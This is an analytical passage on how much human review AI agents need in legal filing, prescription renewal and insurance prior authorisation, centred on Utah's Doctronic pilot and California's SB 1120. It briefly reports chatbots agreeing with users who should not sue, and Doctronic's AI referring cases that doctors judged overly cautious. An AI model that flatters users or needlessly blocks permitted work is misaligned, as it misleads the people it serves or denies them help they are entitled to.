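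The judgment concerns people, but its reasoning helps firms that use agents. If the High Court's ruling had stood, it would have been hard to argue that software could issue a claim when a trained employee could not. Under the appeal ruling, a solicitor could let an agent prepare and issue routine claims if the solicitor really directs the work. The ruling does not on its face require a solicitor to approve each document in advance. A regulator could accept checks on a sample of claims over undisputed invoices and require individual approval once a debtor files a defence.

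The ruling also makes nominal supervision risky. Bristol Law Society's *Mazur* warns that inadequate supervision can still lead to criminal liability, and that firms must be able to prove their supervision is real. An agent cannot commit the offence, so the risk falls on the people who run it. A solicitor nominally responsible for 10,000 claims a year who has read only 20 would struggle to show control, unless test results and enforced limits made up for the lack of reading.

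The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 gives American lawyers similar guidance by applying the association's model rules to generative AI. It does not bind the states, which make their own rules for lawyers. Under the opinion, competent lawyers need a "reasonable understanding" of the tool they use, or help from someone who has it, and must keep up as the tool changes (Foley & Lardner's *ABA says lawyers must understand AI*). For a firm that uses an agent, this means knowing what the agent can access and where it tends to fail, and relearning both after each major update.

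Under Opinion 512, managers must set clear policies on AI, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. If a firm has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate, its lawyers need not read every contract in the full set. But lawyers may not leave advice, negotiation or other work that needs professional judgement to AI alone, however well it performs in tests. The opinion thus allows measured accuracy to replace individual review for work inside the firm, but not when the firm acts for a client in dealings with others.

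### Work inside the firm and work that leaves it

Legal tasks differ in who would notice an error and how soon. Scores on tests of legal agents cannot determine which tasks need supervision, because the same drafting mistake is harmless in a note but harmful in a settlement.

| Task | Who is likely to notice an error | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Search for case law | The lawyer who opens the cases | Agent alone, with a link to each full text |
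| Sort documents for the firm's own use | Perhaps nobody, if the agent misses one | Agent alone, after lawyers have tested it on a sample |
| Write a first draft | The lawyer who edits it | Agent alone; a program checks citations and quotations |
| Send documents to the other side | The opponent | A lawyer approves the set |
| File with a court | The opponent or the judge | A lawyer reads and files, except for tested routine claims |
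| Advise a client | The client, often too late | A lawyer answers for the advice |
| Settle | The client, once it is binding | The client decides, after advice |

Sorting documents appears twice because a document misdirected inside the firm is easier to recover than one sent outside it, as with the tax office's letters. A court may order an opponent to return a confidential email, but it cannot make them forget the contents. The duty of confidentiality also covers internal work, so the firm must know where the agent's supplier stores the documents.

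An agent that drafts filings should not hold the credentials for the court's electronic filing system. A New York lawyer let other people use his credentials to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The magistrate judge treated this as giving up duties a lawyer cannot delegate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026). Some of the papers still contained an AI tool's remark that it had produced a more coherent version of the text.

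An AI agent could settle claims within limits the client sets in advance. The client might authorise it to accept any offer above £800 on a £1,000 debt, and a simple program can enforce that limit. Under Opinion 512, an American lawyer would still have to take part in the negotiation. That seems sensible for an injury claim whose value the client cannot judge, but too strict for a £1,000 invoice, where the limit caps the client's loss at £200.

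### People who have no lawyer

The strongest case for giving legal agents more autonomy is that many people would otherwise get no help. It is unfair to compare an agent with a careful lawyer for a client whose alternative is to give up. Paying a solicitor £200 an hour to recover £900 is uneconomical, and Taquidir said she had expected the process to be too stressful, expensive and slow. If every step needed a solicitor's approval, Garfield's prices would rise towards those of the firms its clients cannot afford, and some valid claims would never start.

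In the American federal courts, the share of civil cases that people other than prisoners file without a lawyer has risen from about 11% to 17%, according to research in Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*. AI-generated text made up 18% of the complaints sampled from early 2026. Some judges see benefits. James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., finds filings by people without lawyers somewhat more coherent than before, and the only invented citations he has seen came from lawyers.

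Critics reply that errors harm the people least able to notice them. A lawyer can look up a citation and knows why a fake one matters, but someone without legal training may not know that a deadline has passed or that the cited law comes from another country. Wendy Beetlestone, chief judge of a federal court in Pennsylvania, says that AI-written replies to a motion to dismiss often explain why the court should dismiss the case. The plaintiffs file them because they cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, while a good lawyer would tell some of them not to sue. In Australia, a former Aldi employee had to pay A$1,230 in costs after relying on AI-generated arguments for a claim that he should have known would fail.

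There is little evidence on results. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* reports that two unpublished American studies found many more filings by people without lawyers but no apparent change in how often they win. More people still win if the win rate stays the same while filings rise. If 5% of such claims succeed and the number of claims rises from 1,000 to 1,600, 80 people win instead of 50. But 1,520 lose instead of 950, and some of them pay the other side's costs. The additional claims also take up judges' time, which delays other cases. One judge in Washington state says that litigants who once filed one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes.

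Both sides have a point, and they differ mostly in the kind of case they consider. In the English small claims court, a losing claimant normally loses the court fee and little more, since the loser rarely pays the winner's legal costs. An agent can make mistakes there without ruining its users. Tenants facing eviction and asylum seekers need legal help at least as badly as Garfield's clients do, but an error would harm them far more. A tenant who misses a hearing because a chatbot misread the date can lose a home, and an asylum seeker can lose much more.

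Clients' protection also depends on who is responsible for the tool. Garfield's clients have named solicitors, compulsory insurance and a regulator to complain to, while people who use a general chatbot usually have none of these. If a regulator made AI-based firms too expensive to run, their clients would probably turn to general chatbots. For small, capped claims, an insured agent whose work is checked by sampling protects people better than a rule requiring a solicitor's approval they cannot afford.

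## Prescription renewals and insurance refusals: who may decide alone

Garfield.Law planned to check every document at first and move to samples later. Utah has put a similar plan into a formal agreement for Doctronic, a telehealth company that renews prescriptions by AI. Doctors review fewer renewals as the system builds up a record. California and a trial in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, instead let software help approve care from the first day but allow only a clinician to refuse it on medical grounds.

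### How a renewal works in Utah

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and Doctronic's service launched publicly in January 2026.

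The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. The AI may renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a dose.

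Customers first prove who they are with a selfie and photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks the name on it. It also searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. A chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and new illnesses.

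The system must pass the case to a doctor if the records conflict, the dose has changed or the case falls outside clinical guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see when an AI issued a renewal and can refer it to a doctor. If the system refuses a renewal, the patient can get a free video consultation, so the system's refusal is not final.

### What 250 renewals can show

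| Phase | What doctors review | Error rate they could rule out if every case were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal for the first 250 patients, before it reaches the pharmacy | Above 1.2% |
| 2 | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients, after the event | Above about 0.24%, counting both phases |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | Above 6% in a month with 50 reviews |

The signed agreement set the first threshold at 250 patients in total, although press reports in January gave it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The state has since changed it, and according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions, and only with the office's approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only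 a 10% sample in the second phase, which is less than the signed agreement requires.

Counting renewals by group is a clear improvement, because a good record with allergy tablets shows little about heart drugs. But the groups may still be too broad. The agreement lists five drugs in the class for preventing blood clots, including aspirin and the much riskier rivaroxaban. If most of the 250 renewals were for aspirin, rivaroxaban would advance largely because of aspirin's record.

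The 250 prescriptions may also come from far fewer than 250 people. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many customers renew a second or third drug almost immediately. If the system misunderstands a patient's history, all of that patient's renewals may be wrong for the same reason.

By the 3/*n* rule, even 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals a month could include 120 wrong ones. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no error limit or other pass mark, so the decision to advance depends on the office's judgement.

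### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

If the remaining 3% were errors, a group of 250 renewals would contain seven or eight errors. With seven, the true error rate could still be about 5%. Few of these disagreements seem to have been dangerous. In an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

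The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, never those the first had approved. If each doctor independently had a 30% chance of passing a wrong renewal, at least one of the two would pass it 51% of the time. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral too cautious in 31% of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that such caution is welcome in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would be reasonable, but the additional approvals would be borderline cases, for which the existing record provides the least evidence, so the count of 250 should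 then start again.

Agreement between doctors and the AI is also limited evidence of safety, as the American College of Physicians objected. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That suggests the AI reads a file about as well as a doctor does, but the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney diagnosis, the AI and the doctor would both approve the renewal and the state would record an agreement.

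### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

Eleven members of Utah's medical board, who had learned of the programme only after it was live, asked the state in April to suspend it. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment because patients may otherwise stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, noted that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

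The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This answers the worry about the first phase but not the objection to the third, when most renewals will reach patients without a doctor's review.

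The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) offers a better defence by comparing the AI with what patients get now. Covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and running out of medicine also harms people.

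The memo acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Recent test results also matter most in long-term illness, which the programme targets. The memo says the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes requiring recent laboratory results for certain blood thinners and a diuretic. The original list therefore seems to have been broader than its description.

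The office therefore proposed tighter rules for some drugs. For three drugs that prevent clots, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent operations and painkillers such as ibuprofen, and pass the case to a doctor if any answer was yes. Patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. For all drugs, the office preferred that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full health records. The state has removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine.

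### Who is liable, and what the state learns

Each AI renewal names a licensed doctor as the prescriber, though that doctor may have had no other part in it. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline doctors just for being named on renewals they left to the AI. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must either carry malpractice insurance or cover claims from its own funds.

Doctronic's terms of service originally said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported a fee of $4 per renewal, so the cap would almost always have been $200, even for a life-threatening bleed. The office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and lift the cap for AI renewals, and it now bars companies in its programme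 from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

Every month Doctronic reports how many requests its AI accepted and declined, how often doctors agreed and what users complained about, along with a random selection of cases. It must also report any harm it learns about, but a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding after a renewal may never tell Doctronic. The state could learn more by matching renewals with hospital records, much as HMRC matched flights with benefit claims, but it would need to investigate each match before drawing conclusions.

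An outside security team also tried to misuse the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The state concluded that these vulnerabilities posed little risk to typical users and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled drugs. Someone could still lie about side effects to keep getting a drug on the list, although people can lie to doctors too.

Doctronic was still in the first phase in August. The agreement's first year ended in October, and the office can extend the agreement twice, for 12 months each time. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the programme. Whether Doctronic also needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration remains disputed, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026)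 whether they had sought it.

In October Utah approved three more health trials. In one, Nolla Health's AI may choose among eight acne creams and gels for new patients. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' weekly, and then at least 10% each month. A hundred cases without an error show only that the error rate is below 3%, but the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin. Nolla met the medical board before launch, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

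### Approvals by software, refusals by clinicians

Many American insurers pay for an operation or a nursing home stay only if they have approved it beforehand. This step, called *prior authorisation*, can go wrong in two ways. A wrong refusal leaves a patient without care, and the patient knows it. A wrong approval costs the insurer money and may expose the patient to needless surgery, but neither patient nor doctor will complain, because they got what they asked for.

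An insurer has a financial reason to look for wrong approvals and much less reason to look for wrong refusals. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, guards against wrong refusals by barring software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the medical question may do so, after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. The software also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

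The law still allows insurers to approve requests automatically and to use software to refuse them on other grounds, such as a lapsed policy. Because it is a state law, it does not apply to many employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law governs.

Patients' complaints alone would not expose most wrong refusals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private insurers running Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals appealed. The 82% probably overstates the general error rate, since people are likely to appeal the strongest cases. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general checked a random sample of refused requests and found that 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules.

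Whether software advises staff or decides for them also matters in the lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. Families of people insured by UnitedHealth sued in 2023, alleging that the company used the estimates to cut off care and pressed its staff to keep to them. They put the tool's error rate at 90%, but that figure comes from the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. UnitedHealth replies that the tool only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue.

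If the allegation about staff is true, having people make the final decisions did very little to protect patients, because employees whose managers judge them by how closely they follow an estimate cannot freely depart from it, whatever their qualifications.

### A refusal signed in 1.2 seconds

The strongest objection to California's approach is that a clinician can sign refusals without reading them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payments for common, inexpensive tests and did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment.

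A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each case could sign 24,000 refusals in an eight-hour day, compared with 48 at ten minutes each. SB 1120 should rule out the faster pace for medical decisions, because nobody can consider a patient's history in a second. But a regulator can enforce this only if it can see how long each reviewer took and which documents they opened. The experiments on rubber-stamping suggest also testing reviewers with planted errors, because a reviewer can open a file without reading it.

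Genuine review also makes refusing a claim more expensive than approving it. If a doctor costs $200 an hour, a ten-minute review costs about $33, so an insurer has little reason to contest a $30 test. A 1.2-second review costs about seven cents, which makes almost any bill worth contesting. Having a clinician read each file can therefore prevent some wrong refusals, because the insurer will stop proposing those that would cost more to review than they save.

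Medicare's trial has a similar rule but a stronger incentive to refuse. The *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction* model, or WISeR, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers selected treatments with a history of overuse or fraud, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for these treatments, and a licensed clinician must decide on any refusal. Doctors may resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

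Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. If the share is 10%, a refusal that prevents a $10,000 treatment earns the company $1,000, while ten minutes of a doctor's time costs $33. The company gains whether the treatment was useless or the patient's doctor gave up. Lower spending alone would show only that fewer people received the treatments. To tell the two cases apart, Medicare could have clinicians with no stake in the savings re-examine a random sample of refusals, and it could follow up patients whose doctors did not resubmit.

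### What a bank or benefits office would need

To copy Utah's design, an institution must be able to check quickly whether each decision was right, using sources other than the agent's summary. The tax office's payments agent would need more than 800 error-free cases to show that its error rate was low enough to drop review on cost grounds. After 250, the rate could still be more than three times too high. The office would also have to set the pass mark beforehand, count cases separately for each kind of family, and return the agent to full review after a serious error or a change to the model.

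A bank could run the same kind of trial for an agent that closes money-laundering alerts, provided that analysts investigated the trial cases themselves. If they only read the agent's reasons for closing an alert, the trial would have the same weakness as Utah's first results. It should also last long enough for mistakes to surface, which can take months in both banking and medicine.

California's design would suit a benefits office that let an agent grant claims and left refusals and suspensions to officials. If the agent granted 8,000 of 10,000 claims, officials spending 20 minutes on each of the other 2,000 would need about 670 hours, compared with about 3,300 hours to review all 10,000. The office would also need deadlines, because a claim left in an official's queue for six weeks does the same harm as a refusal. Californian insurers generally have five business days to decide an ordinary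 request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one.

The office would also have to bear the cost of claims it wrongly granted. If it later demanded the money back from families who had answered every question honestly, automatic approval would have put them in debt. Dishonest claimants would learn what the agent accepts, so the office would need to limit what the agent can grant alone and randomly check the claims it approved.

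The design does not carry over to money-laundering alerts, because closing an alert favours the customer and nobody complains about a wrong closure. If a person had to review only reports to the authorities, the agent would close alerts without anyone checking for errors.
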